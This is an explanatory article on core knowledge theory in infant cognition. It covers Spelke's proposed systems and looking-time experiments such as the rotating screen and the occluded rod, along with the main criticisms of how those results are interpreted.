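# Core knowledge theory: early priors about objects, agents, number and geometry

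## What does core knowledge theory claim?

Core knowledge theory is an account in developmental psychology of where human knowledge begins. According to the theory, infants start life with a handful of specialised mental systems. Each system represents one kind of thing, such as objects or places, by a few abstract properties, and many other animals have the same systems. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has been the theory's leading advocate since the 1990s, and Renee Baillargeon, Susan Carey and Karen Wynn also helped build it.

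Core knowledge theory is meant to explain how young children learn so much from so little evidence. Before they start school, children master a native language, find their way around, work out how things move, and take on many customs and beliefs of the people near them. Adults teach them little of this, and infants learn even in cultures where adults rarely speak to them. Spelke (2022), in *What Babies Know*, compares children's learning, which is both fast and flexible, with two kinds of learning in other animals. A newly hatched chick learns very quickly who its mother is, but it cannot use the same mechanism to learn the way home. A dog can learn that a bell means food, or almost any other regularity, but only slowly.

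One old answer is that people learn everything with a single, powerful capacity for finding regularities in experience. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, trace this view to Locke and Hume and also find it in modern work on neural networks. Mark Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, calls it radical empiricism and describes several problems with it. Learning takes time, and it is dangerous to learn survival skills by trial and error. Some knowledge also appears so early that infants can hardly have had the experiences needed to learn it. A concept such as cause has no particular look or sound, so it is hard to see how a learner could build it from sensations alone.

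The opposite answer is that evolution gave the mind many separate devices, or modules, one for each problem that human ancestors faced. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed the best-known example, a module for detecting people who cheat in cooperative ventures. Cain doubts that anyone can show cheating was a problem, because hunter-gatherers lived in small, close-knit bands with little chance or reason to cheat. It is also unclear how devices that evolved on the African savannah would let people live in the Arctic, or why human childhood lasts so long if the knowledge is already in place.

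Core knowledge theorists stand between these positions. They hold that the mind has a small number of separate systems and that later skills and beliefs build on them. Each system is domain-specific, meaning that it applies to only one kind of thing. A domain-general capacity, such as learning which events tend to follow which, works on anything. Spelke (1994), in *Initial knowledge*, illustrated domain specificity with the rules that infants seem to follow. Infants expect one inanimate object to affect another's motion only by touching it, but they do not expect this of people, who can influence each other at a distance. They expect an object to hold together, but the youngest children accept a set whose members lie apart. Young children also accept that two lines can cross at a point, although two solid objects cannot be in the same place.

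This position adds a second source of knowledge to general learning. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, reviving an argument of Locke's, prefers a theory with only one source because it is simpler. Cain replies that spiders do not learn to spin webs, trout do not learn where to lay their eggs, and the human body consists of specialised organs. A mind with no evolved specialisation would then be an exception in nature, and the empiricist's theory may not be the simpler one. Simplicity does little to decide between the theories, so the case has to rest on experiments.

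### From four systems to six

Most of the theory was already in place in 1994. Spelke counted a creature as knowing something if it systematically used that knowledge to infer things it could not perceive. By that standard, she concluded, infants have knowledge of physics, psychology, number and geometry. Young infants seemed to expect objects to move on connected paths, but they did not seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, although they see things fall every day. She generalised that early knowledge captures what is most reliable about a kind of thing, even when something else is more obvious. All visible objects move continuously, but some unsupported ones, such as balloons, can stay up. Later learning tends to start with what is obvious instead, so children learn that plants are green before they learn that plants grow and reproduce. She took this pattern as a reason to doubt that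 infants learn their first principles from experience, a doubt that other psychologists dispute.

By 2007 Spelke and Kinzler had restated the four as systems for objects, agents, number and the geometry of the surroundings, and had added a tentative fifth for social partners. In this literature, an agent is a being that moves itself and acts to reach goals. The evidence for the fifth system came from infants' preferences. In one study, six-month-olds watched films of two bilingual women, one speaking English and the other Spanish. When the women then appeared side by side, smiling and silent, the infants looked longer at the one who had spoken English, their native language. Each woman spoke Spanish to half of the infants, so the women's appearance cannot explain the result. However, infants' preferences do depend on experience. Three-month-olds' preference for faces of one race varied with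 their family and the community around them. At most, then, a core system could include the tendency to sort people into groups, but not the groups themselves.

*What Babies Know* lists six systems. The system for the geometry of the surroundings became the place system, and Spelke added one for the forms of things. The social system now concerns beings who share experiences, instead of emphasizing "us" and "them". It also includes imitation and other matters that the 2007 list placed under agents.

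| System | What it represents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Distances and directions of the ground's boundaries, ridges and cliffs | Furniture; colours and patterns on floors |
| Objects | Solid, connected bodies that persist out of sight and move on contact | Animals, which move themselves |
| Number | Roughly how many things or events a set contains | Exact large numbers |
| Agents | Beings that cause their own motion and act efficiently towards goals | The look of any one species; social engagement |
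| Social beings | Beings that engage with one another, share experiences and form lasting bonds | What sets a human face apart from a sheep's |
| Forms | Shapes and functions of living things, above all plants, and later of tools | The layout of the terrain |

The evidence for the six systems is uneven. Spelke describes places, objects and number as the best understood systems and introduces the other three as hypotheses. The form system has the weakest support. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) calls it the least studied and leaves it out of her summary for brevity. It also fits poorly with her 1994 paper, which listed plants among the things infants seem to lack systematic knowledge of.

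Other researchers propose different numbers of systems. Carey recognises three, for objects, agents and number. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, accept that some concepts are inborn but find a scheme of six systems "too confining". In her reply to commentaries on her book, Spelke counts nine commentators who want more systems. One proposed addition is a system for substances such as liquids and sand, which infants can tell apart from solid objects. Spelke replies that infants may instead learn about substances, and that tests on newborns, or on animals raised with restricted experience, could settle the question.

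### What the systems have in common

The list of core systems can grow, and a proposed system qualifies if it shares certain properties with the others. Spelke (2000) described core systems as limited in three ways. They are domain-specific, task-specific (each solves only a few problems), and encapsulated (each works largely without the rest of what the mind knows). Hauser and Spelke (2004), in *Evolutionary and developmental foundations of human knowledge*, added that the systems run automatically, whatever a person believes or wants.

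*What Babies Know* gives a longer list of the core systems' properties. The systems are ancient. Humans share the place system with fish, whose lineage split from the human one some 500 million years ago. The systems appear early, and Spelke calls them innate where there is evidence that they work from an infant's first encounters with the things they represent. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) argue in *How do babies come to know what babies know?* that the word "innate" leaves the process of development unexplained. The systems are abstract, because they represent properties that no sense organ registers directly, such as the solidity of an untouched object or the goal of an action. They are unconscious, so only experiments can reveal them. They also work the same way throughout life.

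Similar behaviour is not enough to show that two ages or two species share a system. In Hauser and Spelke's example, children of two, three and four who are asked "How many?" all point to the toys in turn and recite the number words, but only the oldest understand that the words stand for quantities. A shared limit is better evidence. Infants lose track of hidden objects beyond about three, and Spelke reports a similar limit of about four for adult monkeys and for human adults who follow moving shapes on a screen.

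Spelke argues that these properties belong together, so that a system with some of them probably has the rest. If a system first arose in a common ancestor of humans and fish, its content must be very general to have stayed useful to all of that ancestor's descendants, which now live in very different environments. The concept *plant* would be general enough, unlike *coconut*. Content that is useful in every habitat is also likely to be useful at every age and in every culture, so the system should last beyond infancy. The system must also have kept working as newer brain systems evolved that might have suppressed it, which is more likely if it runs automatically and outside conscious control. To guide action, it should also switch on whenever the animal attends to the right kind of thing.

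Each step of the argument makes a property likely but not certain. Imprinting in chicks, for example, is early, automatic and presumably old, yet it operates only in the first days of life. The argument is better as a guide to research than as a proof, and Spelke uses it that way. After finding the profile in places, objects and number, she looked for it elsewhere.

Kaicher, Conti and colleagues (2024), in *Is core knowledge a natural subdivision of infant cognition?*, challenge the profile by pointing to abilities that fit it but are not on the list. One-month-olds hear speech sounds as belonging to distinct categories, and macaques divide the sounds at the same point. Newborns can tell apart different patterns of syllables. Spelke leaves such abilities out because, in her view, core knowledge concerns which entities the world contains and how they behave. Kaicher and colleagues doubt that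 this clearly separates core knowledge from other abilities, since the number system applies to sets of anything and grows more precise with schooling. Their objection weakens the idea that core knowledge is a distinct type of cognition, but not the evidence for any single system.

### Between perception and belief

When experimental psychologists began to study infants' minds in the late 1950s, most thought that knowledge came only from inborn senses and learned beliefs. Spelke places core systems between the two. These systems are automatic and unconscious, like perception, but they also support inferences about things that nobody can see, as beliefs do.

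Spelke's example is the expectation that an inanimate object changes its motion only when something touches it. This expectation is not a perception, because it also applies to objects that are out of sight. It is not an ordinary belief either, because educated adults believe the opposite. They tell their children that the earth moves around the sun, though nothing touches it. If the expectation were an ordinary belief, they would have given it up when they learned about gravity. On Spelke's account, they keep both: an automatic system holds the expectation, while their explicit thinking holds the astronomy. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, make a similar point about physicists, who predict events very precisely using theories in which particles move discontinuously.

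Spelke came to this view after 1988, when she classed infants' understanding of objects with explicit reasoning. She now calls that a mistake. Brian Scholl and others later found that adults share the infant system and use it unconsciously, and that it is subject to limits of attention that do not apply to deliberate thought.

Everyday words describe such a system poorly. In 1978 Spelke told her senior colleague Henry Gleitman about her first results on how infants see objects. He replied that babies see, at best, "schmobjects", and Spelke agrees. An infant who can track a solid body behind a screen still knows almost nothing about cups, chairs or cars.

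### Priors and inductive biases

Any set of observations fits more than one general rule, so a learner who generalises at all must favour some rules over others. An inductive bias is any tendency of this kind, inborn or learned. A prior is a narrower notion: it is what the learner assumes before seeing the data, in the form of a probability for each hypothesis. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data:

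P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Here *h* is a hypothesis and *d* the data. P(h) is the prior, P(d | h) is how strongly the hypothesis predicts the data, and P(h | d) is how probable the hypothesis is given the data. Suppose that a ball rolls behind a screen and an identical ball rolls out on the other side. Either one ball travelled the whole way, or the first ball vanished and a second one came into being. Both hypotheses predict exactly what the observer saw, so the observation doesn't favor either one. A learner who gave the single-ball hypothesis a probability of 99% beforehand will still give it 99% afterwards, because the preference comes entirely from the prior.

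Calling a core system a prior is an interpretation from Bayesian modelling, and the theory can do without it. In 1994 Spelke wrote of principles and constraints. The Bayesian reading of the object system owes much to Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who compare the system to a video game's physics engine, a program that calculates the next positions and motions of objects from their current ones. Such a model can predict where a hidden object will be, and it can be run backwards with Bayes' rule to infer unseen properties such as an object's weight. Spelke finds this a useful way of thinking but writes about it conditionally, and she knows of no detailed model of the social system.

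Principles and priors differ in how they respond to contrary evidence. Spelke argued in 1994 that core principles should survive unchanged because everyday experience keeps confirming them, people resist giving up their central ideas, and anything that violates the principles doesn't count as a member of the domain. For example, if a machine turns out to control what looks like a person, we conclude that it is a robot and still think that people choose their actions. In contrast, enough contrary evidence will outweigh any prior short of certainty. Liu and Xu (2024), in *Not all core knowledge systems are created equal*, point to recent studies in which adults and preschoolers revised basic principles about objects and agents after small amounts of counterevidence. Those results fit a prior better than a fixed principle, though they would still be compatible with a fixed core if the participants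 had changed only their explicit judgments.

### A claim about infants and a claim about adults

The theory makes two separable claims, that infants have these systems and that the systems continue to guide learning and reasoning in adults. Spelke divided the second claim into two parts, that the systems persist and that people use them to build new skills such as arithmetic, reading and the use of maps.

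Infants might have the systems and later lose them, much as one scientific theory replaces another. The psychologist Alison Gopnik sees cognitive development as "theories all the way down", but Carey and Spelke reply in *Science and Core Knowledge* that the infant's systems resemble theories only in some respects. Alternatively, the systems might persist for tracking moving things and navigating but contribute little to arithmetic. No experiment on five-month-olds can rule out either possibility, so the second claim needs its own evidence from older children and adults.

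Some researchers also suggest that adults use the same systems as priors when they infer a rule from a few examples, as in the coloured-grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). This claim does not follow from the other two. An adult might track moving dots with the system that infants use, but solve a grid puzzle with ideas about symmetry and counting learned at school.

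## How can a baby's looking show what it expects?

Infants cannot say what they expect, so researchers have to infer it from what infants do. For a long time the main evidence came from whether they searched for hidden objects. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget hid attractive toys under cloths and saw that babies younger than about nine months did not lift the cloth, although they could lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that for a young infant an object stops existing when it goes out of sight. But to search, a baby must lift the cloth in order to grasp the toy, and babies start to combine actions like this only at about nine months. A younger baby might know where the toy is and still be unable to get it.

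Looking is much easier for young infants than searching, and most of the evidence about them comes from how long they look. Researchers collect most of this evidence with two procedures.

Habituation is the decline in an infant's looking when the same event repeats. Each trial ends when the infant looks away for a set time, often two seconds. When looking has dropped by about half, the experimenter shows something different. If looking rises again, the infant can tell the two events apart, but this doesn't show that the infant expected anything. A baby who looks longer at a green ball after many red ones may only have noticed the new colour.

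In violation-of-expectation experiments, researchers compare how long infants look at two outcomes, one consistent with some principle, such as that solid things cannot pass through each other, and one that breaks it. *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning* (Baillargeon, Li and colleagues, 2009) explains that when infants reliably look longer at the second outcome, researchers infer that they hold the expectation, detect the violation and are surprised by it. "Surprise" here means heightened attention, and infants need not look startled. The inference depends on good controls, because any two events differ in several ways and an infant may be responding to any of them.

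### The rotating screen

The best-known example, *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985), tested Piaget's claim without requiring infants to search. Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. A wooden screen lying flat on the stage floor rotated 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until it lay flat on the far side, and then rotated back. The infants watched this movement until their looking time on three trials in a row had fallen to half of what it was on the first three, which took about seven trials on average.

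The experimenters then put a bright yellow box behind the screen. As the screen rose, it hid the box. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it would touch the box, and came back. In the impossible event, it kept going through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were not there, then returned to reveal the box still in place. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second, identical stage with no box. They switched the lights in mid-movement to replace one stage with the other, and adults who did not know the set-up saw only a flicker. The observers who timed the infants' looking could not see the events, and the parents wore glasses that blocked their view.

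The impossible event repeated the movement that the infants had just grown tired of, while the possible event showed a new one. So infants who forgot about the hidden box should have looked longer at the possible event. Instead, the 21 infants, about five and a half months old, looked longer at the impossible one. If infants had no real preference, a difference that large would occur by chance about four times in 10,000.

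To check whether babies simply like large movements, the experimenters showed another 22 infants the same two rotations with the box beside the screen, where it blocked neither rotation. These infants had no overall preference, although those who saw the full rotation first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials.

In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the experiment with younger babies. The table gives the average looking time per trial in seconds.

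| Infants | Full rotation | Shorter rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box behind the screen | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| Nearly 4 months, box, fast habituators | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| Nearly 4 months, box, slow habituators | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, toy in place of box, fast habituators | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3½ months, toy in place of box, slow habituators | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The result at four and a half months is clear for the group, but individual infants varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 20.6 seconds for the impossible event. The result for the younger babies is weaker and comes from about half of them. As a whole group they showed no preference, and Baillargeon divided them into fast and slow habituators only after seeing the data. That kind of split can easily produce a pattern by chance, so she tested a new group with a different object, a Mr. Potato Head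 toy, and found the same difference between fast and slow habituators.

### Leaner readings of the same result

Familiarity could explain the looking times without assuming that infants have any idea about hidden objects. Infants who have not finished taking in an event often look longer at it than at a new one. An infant who was still working out the 180-degree movement would look longer at the impossible event because it contained that movement.

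Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, put this into a simple model. Let L be an infant's general level of looking, CS the effect of a change in the screen's movement since habituation, CB the effect of a change in whether a box is present, and P the effect of impossibility. The model adds each effect when the change or the impossibility is there and subtracts it when it is not. After habituation to the full rotation with no box, it predicts:

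Impossible event: L − CS + CB + P

Possible event: L + CS + CB − P

The difference in looking time between the impossible and possible events is 2P − 2CS. Infants may look longer at the impossible event because impossibility attracts them (P is positive) or because they prefer the familiar movement (CS is negative). The 1985 test trials cannot show which explanation is correct.

Bogartz and colleagues therefore habituated 36 infants to one of three events and tested all of them on four. Adding P to the model explained nothing further. Infants who had seen the same habituation event as in 1985 looked for 13.9 seconds at the impossible event and 18.7 seconds at the possible one. This reversed the original result, though the difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 52 infants, varied how often they saw the screen before the test. Those who had seen the full rotation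 three times looked longer at the impossible event, while those who had seen it seven times looked slightly longer at the possible one.

Other laboratories had similar results. According to Bogartz and colleagues, Leslie Cohen and Cara Cashon found that older, well-habituated infants preferred whatever was new and showed no special interest in the impossible event. Schilling, working separately, replicated the 1985 finding, but when he first familiarised infants with the shorter rotation, they looked longer at the possible event. This fits poorly with the original interpretation, because the impossible event was both new to those infants and impossible.

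Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer proposed in 1999 that infants simply prefer to look at more motion. They left out habituation, and infants still looked longer at the impossible event. Infants also looked longer at a 180-degree rotation than at a 112-degree one when there was no box. But Bogartz and colleagues, who were also critics, reported results that are hard to reconcile with a strong preference for motion. Before they habituated, infants in those experiments looked for almost the same total time at the full rotation (244 seconds) as at the shorter one with a box (243 seconds).

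The control groups provide the best evidence against both readings. Nothing impossible happened in those groups, so the model's prediction reduces to −2CS. If the infants in the main experiment looked longer at the full rotation because it was familiar, or because they preferred motion, the control infants, who had the same habituation, should have done so too. They did not, either in 1985 or in 1987. The 1985 infants had also seen the screen about seven times, and by that point the infants in the later experiment no longer preferred the familiar movement. The familiarity account works only if the main and control groups happened to differ, in both studies, in how familiar they had become with the movement.

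A third lean interpretation does fit the controls. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore suggested in 1998 that infants remember the box in its place and notice a mismatch when the screen lies flat and the box is missing. Infants could do this without believing that the box continued to exist while out of sight. Bogartz and colleagues accept that this plays a part, but point out that it does not explain why the amount of familiarisation matters so much.

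Sylvain Sirois and Iain Jackson later ran a fuller version of the experiment with ten-month-olds. The infants again looked longer at the impossible event, but they also looked longer whenever the screen rotated fully and whenever a box was present, and only the impossible event had both. The original controls were good, but too many later experiments gave different results for this display to establish on its own that five-month-olds know about hidden objects. Evidence for that has to come from other displays and measures.

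### What babies do after an impossible event

If infants detect a violation, it might change more than their looking. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson tested this with 11-month-olds in a 2015 study, summarised in *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events* (Völter, Tomašić and colleagues, 2023). Some infants saw an object do something impossible, such as pass through a wall, hover without support, or vanish behind one screen and reappear from behind another. Others saw a matching but ordinary event. When the infants could then play with that object and with new ones, those who had seen the impossible event explored the object from the event more and were more likely to learn a new property of it.

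Infants who had watched an object go through a wall tended to bang it, while infants who had watched one hover tended to drop it. A general preference for novelty or motion would not predict this difference. In a follow-up experiment, infants explored less when they saw at the end that the wall had a hole in it, so having an explanation seems to have removed their reason to investigate.

These findings make it more likely that long looks can reflect violated expectations, but they do not show where the expectations come from. Infants of 13 months also explored more after an unlikely result in what looked like a random draw of coloured balls, so exploration is not specific to core knowledge. And 11-month-olds have had many more months than three-month-olds to watch things fall and collide.

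Völter and colleagues found the same link between surprise and exploration in pet dogs. The dogs looked longer, and their pupils widened more, when a rolling ball passed behind a narrow pole and did not come out. In another experiment with real objects, the dogs explored the object more after it had behaved impossibly.

### Pupils and hidden toys

Pupil size has an advantage over looking time. Pupils widen with mental effort and surprise as well as in dim light, so a researcher can compare them across two groups of trials that end in exactly the same picture. Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020) showed infants short cartoons in which a toy, such as a boat or a cow, moved into an open doorway and either stopped there or carried on out of view. The door closed for two seconds, then opened to show either the toy or an empty space.

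The 19 infants aged 18 months had wider pupils when the doorway was unexpectedly empty than when the toy had already left. The final picture was identical in both cases, and the infants looked at it for about the same time, so the difference must come from what they remembered or expected. Their pupils showed no similar effect when a toy appeared where none should have been. Ten-month-olds, tested in the same way, did not react to the missing toy.

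This conflicts with the claim that babies of three and a half months already represent hidden objects. Pätzold and Liszkowski suggest that young infants do not do so automatically whenever something goes out of sight, and that the object may first have to matter to them, through their own activity or another person. The test may also be too insensitive at ten months. Sirois and Jackson, who also measured pupils, had earlier found no special reaction to the impossible event, but they did not test older children to check that the method worked. The newer study did so by testing 18-month-olds on the doorway task, which makes its negative result at ten months more informative.

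Brain recordings give some evidence that infants do keep hidden objects in mind. In two studies with electrodes on the scalp, six-month-olds showed the fast electrical rhythm that researchers associate with this ability. Pätzold and Liszkowski note that the rhythm is brief, so it may reflect a memory trace lasting less than a second, which would help a baby recognise a returning object but would be little help in finding a hidden one.

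The gap between looking and searching lasts well beyond infancy. Four-month-olds look longer when a falling object seems to have passed through a shelf. Hood's *Predicting the outcomes of physical events* tested two-year-olds with a search version of this display, and they failed to use the shelf to work out where the object was. One explanation is that noticing a wrong outcome after seeing it is easier than predicting the right one. If so, looking times may reveal a kind of knowledge that a child cannot yet use to guide a search. Much of the dispute is about whether this should be called knowledge at all.

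### Is looking too thin a behaviour?

*How we know what babies know*, by Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler, argues that developmental psychologists read too much into looking time, which is a simple behaviour. A baby may glance at the screen, stare at the box, turn to a parent, frown or wriggle, but the researcher usually records only how many seconds it looked in total. When researchers have checked for signs of surprise, the infants' facial expressions have often not supported the looking-time results.

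They also argue that looking time lacks an external standard. In a good perceptual experiment, the researcher varies something physical, such as the distance between two surfaces, and checks how accurately each person perceives it. A looking-time experiment usually gives only a group average, which cannot show what any one baby knows. Researchers may also count longer looking at either the new or the familiar display as proof that infants tell the two apart, so the preference is hard to interpret.

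Adolph and Schmuckler use Spelke's own early work to show what richer data can add. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed infants a rod that moved back and forth behind a block which hid its middle. Afterwards, the infants looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, as if they had seen the moving rod as a single object. Later researchers used eye tracking and found this pattern in infants who had looked at the visible ends of the rod, but not in those who had looked at the block or the background, a difference the group average did not show. Adolph and Schmuckler also report that babies who have just learned to walk will carefully explore the edge of a drop and then walk straight over it, so paying attention to something does not guarantee understanding what it means.

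Paulus (2022) criticises the violation-of-expectation method more strongly, arguing that it rests on too many doubtful assumptions and that theories built on it are too speculative to support progress. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) defend the method in *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*. They accept that looking time was only the first measure and emphasise that researchers now use many others in the same kind of task.

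Spelke argues that the theory does not depend on any single measure. Very young infants cannot grasp things or move around, so looking is one of the few ways they have to explore. Spelke says that looking and reaching gave converging results in her studies of how infants see the boundaries of objects. Newborn babies and newly hatched chicks also perceive partly hidden objects as whole. Brain imaging shows that fetal mice, before they have seen anything, have waves of activity resembling the patterns of light that later guide their movement. In another study, one-month-olds sucked on a rigid or a flexible nipple, and their looking then varied with whether a visible object moved rigidly. They had never seen the nipple, so its appearance and visual familiarity cannot explain the result.

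Agreement between methods is the right kind of reply, but it supports some claims much better than others. Looking and reaching agree about where one object ends and another begins, and the mouse recordings concern depth. Neither directly tests whether a five-month-old expects a hidden box to stop a screen. On solidity, looking and searching tasks produce different results as late as age two. Stahl and Feigenson's results help most here because they link an infant's long look to a specific and sensible action.

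### Twenty years of looking times

Shari Liu of Johns Hopkins University and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a meta-analysis, a combined analysis of many studies, to test whether infants look longer at impossible events only because those events are new. Each study compared an unexpected outcome, such as a ball floating in mid-air, with an expected one, such as a ball resting on a platform. The expected outcome was also new, because the infants had just been watching something else, such as the ball rolling across the floor. The researchers could therefore measure the response to a violated expectation and the response to novelty in the same experiments. The data covered roughly 20 years, according to OneNeuro's *Babies’ long looks* (2024), an article from Johns Hopkins about the work.

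If infants looked longer at unexpected events only because those events were new, the same factors should predict looking at both unexpected and new events. But age best predicted how long infants looked at unexpected events, while how quickly they had become bored earlier in the experiment best predicted how long they looked at new ones. This is good evidence that violation of expectation is not only a preference for novelty. It is weaker evidence against other simple explanations, such as a preference for larger movements, which could also change with age. The pooled analysis also cannot show which expectation infants hold in a given display.

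The reliability of a meta-analysis also depends on the studies it includes. A stronger test is for many laboratories to run the same procedure, with the analysis fixed in advance. Such projects are still uncommon in infant research. A prominent one tested whether babies favour characters who help others, but it recorded which character they reached for, not how long they looked.

The strength of a finding about objects, agents or number depends heavily on how the experiment was designed. A result from one laboratory, with twenty or so infants and a single pair of test events, is only weak evidence, even if the difference is highly significant. It deserves more confidence if the control infants saw the same movements and objects without any violation, if infants behave as expected on a measure other than looking, and if researchers who doubted the result have also obtained it. The response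 to unexpected events also depends on age, so a clear effect at ten months is poor evidence about what a newborn expects.

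## What do infants know about objects?

In 1994 Spelke attributed three principles to the object system. Cohesion means that an object stays in one piece and keeps its boundaries as it moves. Continuity means that an object follows one connected path through space and time. Contact means that objects change each other's motion if and only if they touch. Researchers often list a fourth principle, solidity, which means that two objects cannot be in the same place at once. Spelke put solidity under continuity, because two objects could not both continue to exist if they merged into the same space.

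The wording of the principles has changed as results came in. *Principles of Object Perception* (Spelke, 1990) listed cohesion, boundedness, rigidity and "no action at a distance". By 1994, cohesion included boundedness, contact included no action at a distance, and rigidity was no longer on the list.

### The partly hidden rod

The main evidence for cohesion comes from a study of how infants see partly hidden objects. An adult who sees a broom handle above and below a table top sees one broom, and two older theories explained this differently. Gestalt psychologists, whose school began in Germany in the early twentieth century, held that the nervous system naturally tends towards the simplest and most regular arrangement, so it joins parts that match in colour, line up, form a regular shape or move together. If so, infants should see whole objects as soon as they can detect matching colours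 and aligned edges. Piaget thought that infants see only a patchwork of visible surfaces until they learn to coordinate their actions on objects, which takes much of the first two years.

In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) tested both theories on four-month-olds. A black rod, 53 centimetres long and slightly tilted, slid from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. The infants watched until their looking had fallen by half. The experimenters then removed the block and showed two displays in turn: a complete rod, and two short rods with a gap where the block had been. Infants who had perceived one long rod should look longer at the two pieces, and those who had perceived two separate ends should look longer at the complete rod. For half of the infants, the original rod had been in two pieces with the gap behind the block, so the visible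 parts did not show whether the rod was complete.

Kellman and Spelke then changed what moved and what the hidden object looked like. The table shows how many more seconds infants looked at each test object when they first saw it than on the last trial before the test. Each row is a separate group of 16 infants.

| What infants first saw | Whole object | Object with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moving behind a still block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
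| Top of the rod moving, bottom still | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Rod and block both still | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Rod and block moving together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Block moving in front of a still rod | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Still triangle behind a still block | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Rod and irregular shape moving together | 5.4 | 19.6 |

Infants saw the two visible ends of the rod as a single object only when the ends moved together behind a still block. When the rod was still, infants treated the whole rod and the broken rod as equally new, even though the visible ends matched in colour and lined up exactly. They could tell the two apart, because infants who had first seen either one in full view looked longer at the other. They had also noticed the rod behind the block. When a further test showed pieces with a gap larger than the block, so that parts of the rod that had been visible were missing, infants looked longer at the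 pieces. Kellman and Spelke concluded that infants saw the still rod continue behind the block but had no definite impression of how, much as an adult has no definite impression of what is in the next room.

The last two rows bear most directly on the Gestalt theory. A triangle is very regular, but its regularity did not help infants see it as one object. In the last row, a black rod stuck out above the block and an irregular red shape with black speckles stuck out below it. The two parts did not match or line up, but they moved together, and infants treated them as one object. Ten university students rated the same displays and gave much more weight to regularity. Of all the displays they saw as one object, they were least sure about the moving rod and irregular shape.

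Although moving together, or "common fate", is a Gestalt principle, Kellman and Spelke argue that infants' use of it does not support the Gestalt theory. The theory explained all its principles by a single tendency towards simplicity, and infants who follow one principle and ignore the rest do not show such a tendency. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) later separated movement in the world from movement across the eye. When the infant's chair moved along with the rod, so that the rod stayed in the same part of the infant's view, infants still saw one rod. When only the chair moved, they did not, although the rod's image shifted. The findings also count against Piaget's account, because four-month-olds see the rod as one object before they can search for objects or handle them with any skill.

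Nearly all of the effect came from the first pair of test trials, and the infants showed no preference on the second pair. Sensitivity to colour and shape grows with age. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, in *Gestalt relations and object perception*, found that relations of colour and shape did not affect how three-month-olds divided a scene into objects, and had weak effects at five and nine months. The Gestalt psychologists were therefore wrong about where object perception starts, though they described adults fairly well.

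### Paths, barriers and collisions

Experimenters have tested whether infants expect objects to move continuously, using two screens with a gap between them. An object comes out from the outer edge of the left screen and goes back behind it. After a pause, an identical object does the same at the outer edge of the right screen, and nothing ever appears in the gap. If objects move on connected paths, there must be two objects. Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor, in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, report that five-month-olds draw this conclusion. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, repeated the experiment with ten-month-olds. When the screens moved aside, 12 infants looked for an average of 9.3 seconds at a single object and 7.5 seconds at two. Before they saw any movement, the same infants had looked slightly longer at two.

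Another 12 infants saw an object cross the gap and then looked longer at two objects than at one. They may have expected one object, or they may have looked longer only because two was a change after watching one for so long. Younger infants in the original version had no clear preference after seeing an object cross the gap. This was correct, since one object crossing a gap does not rule out another that stays hidden.

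The rotating screen is the most famous test of solidity. In a simpler one, four-month-olds look longer when a falling object seems to pass through a shelf. From such experiments, Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992) concluded in *Origins of knowledge* that young infants use continuity and solidity, but not gravity or inertia, to reason about objects. A later experiment tested inertia, the tendency of a moving object to keep going the same way. An object moved behind a screen and came to rest either where its motion should have taken it or where it could have arrived only by changing direction on its own. Infants did not look longer at the impossible outcome. If anything, they looked longer at the ordinary one, which was also the less familiar sight.

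Evidence that infants expect objects to move each other by contact goes back to an experiment Ball ran in 1973. One object moved behind a screen, and a second object, half hidden at the other side, then started to move in the same direction. Adults who see this assume that the first object hit the second. Once infants had lost interest, Ball removed the screen and showed them either a collision or the first object stopping short and the second moving off anyway. Infants looked longer at the event without a collision than infants who had never seen the hidden version. They had probably inferred a collision behind the screen, so only the event without one was new. Other researchers replicated the result in 1993, and related displays have worked with three-month-olds.

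### A duck and a ball

Infants can follow an object by its path, but for most of the first year they seem not to use its appearance as well. Xu and Carey showed ten-month-olds one wide screen. A yellow toy duck came out on one side and went back, then a white foam ball came out on the other side and went back. Adults conclude that there are at least two toys behind the screen. After several rounds, the experimenter moved the screen aside to show either both toys or only one.

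Infants prefer looking at two different toys over one, so Xu and Carey first measured that preference in 16 infants who had seen no toys emerge. Twelve of them looked longer at two toys. Of the 16 who had watched the duck and the ball take turns, 15 looked longer at two toys, so they showed no sign of surprise at a single toy. Another 16 infants saw both toys together for about three seconds before the turns began, and only five of them looked longer at two toys. Briefly seeing the toys in two places at once reduced the preference for two toys, while repeatedly seeing them one at a time did not.

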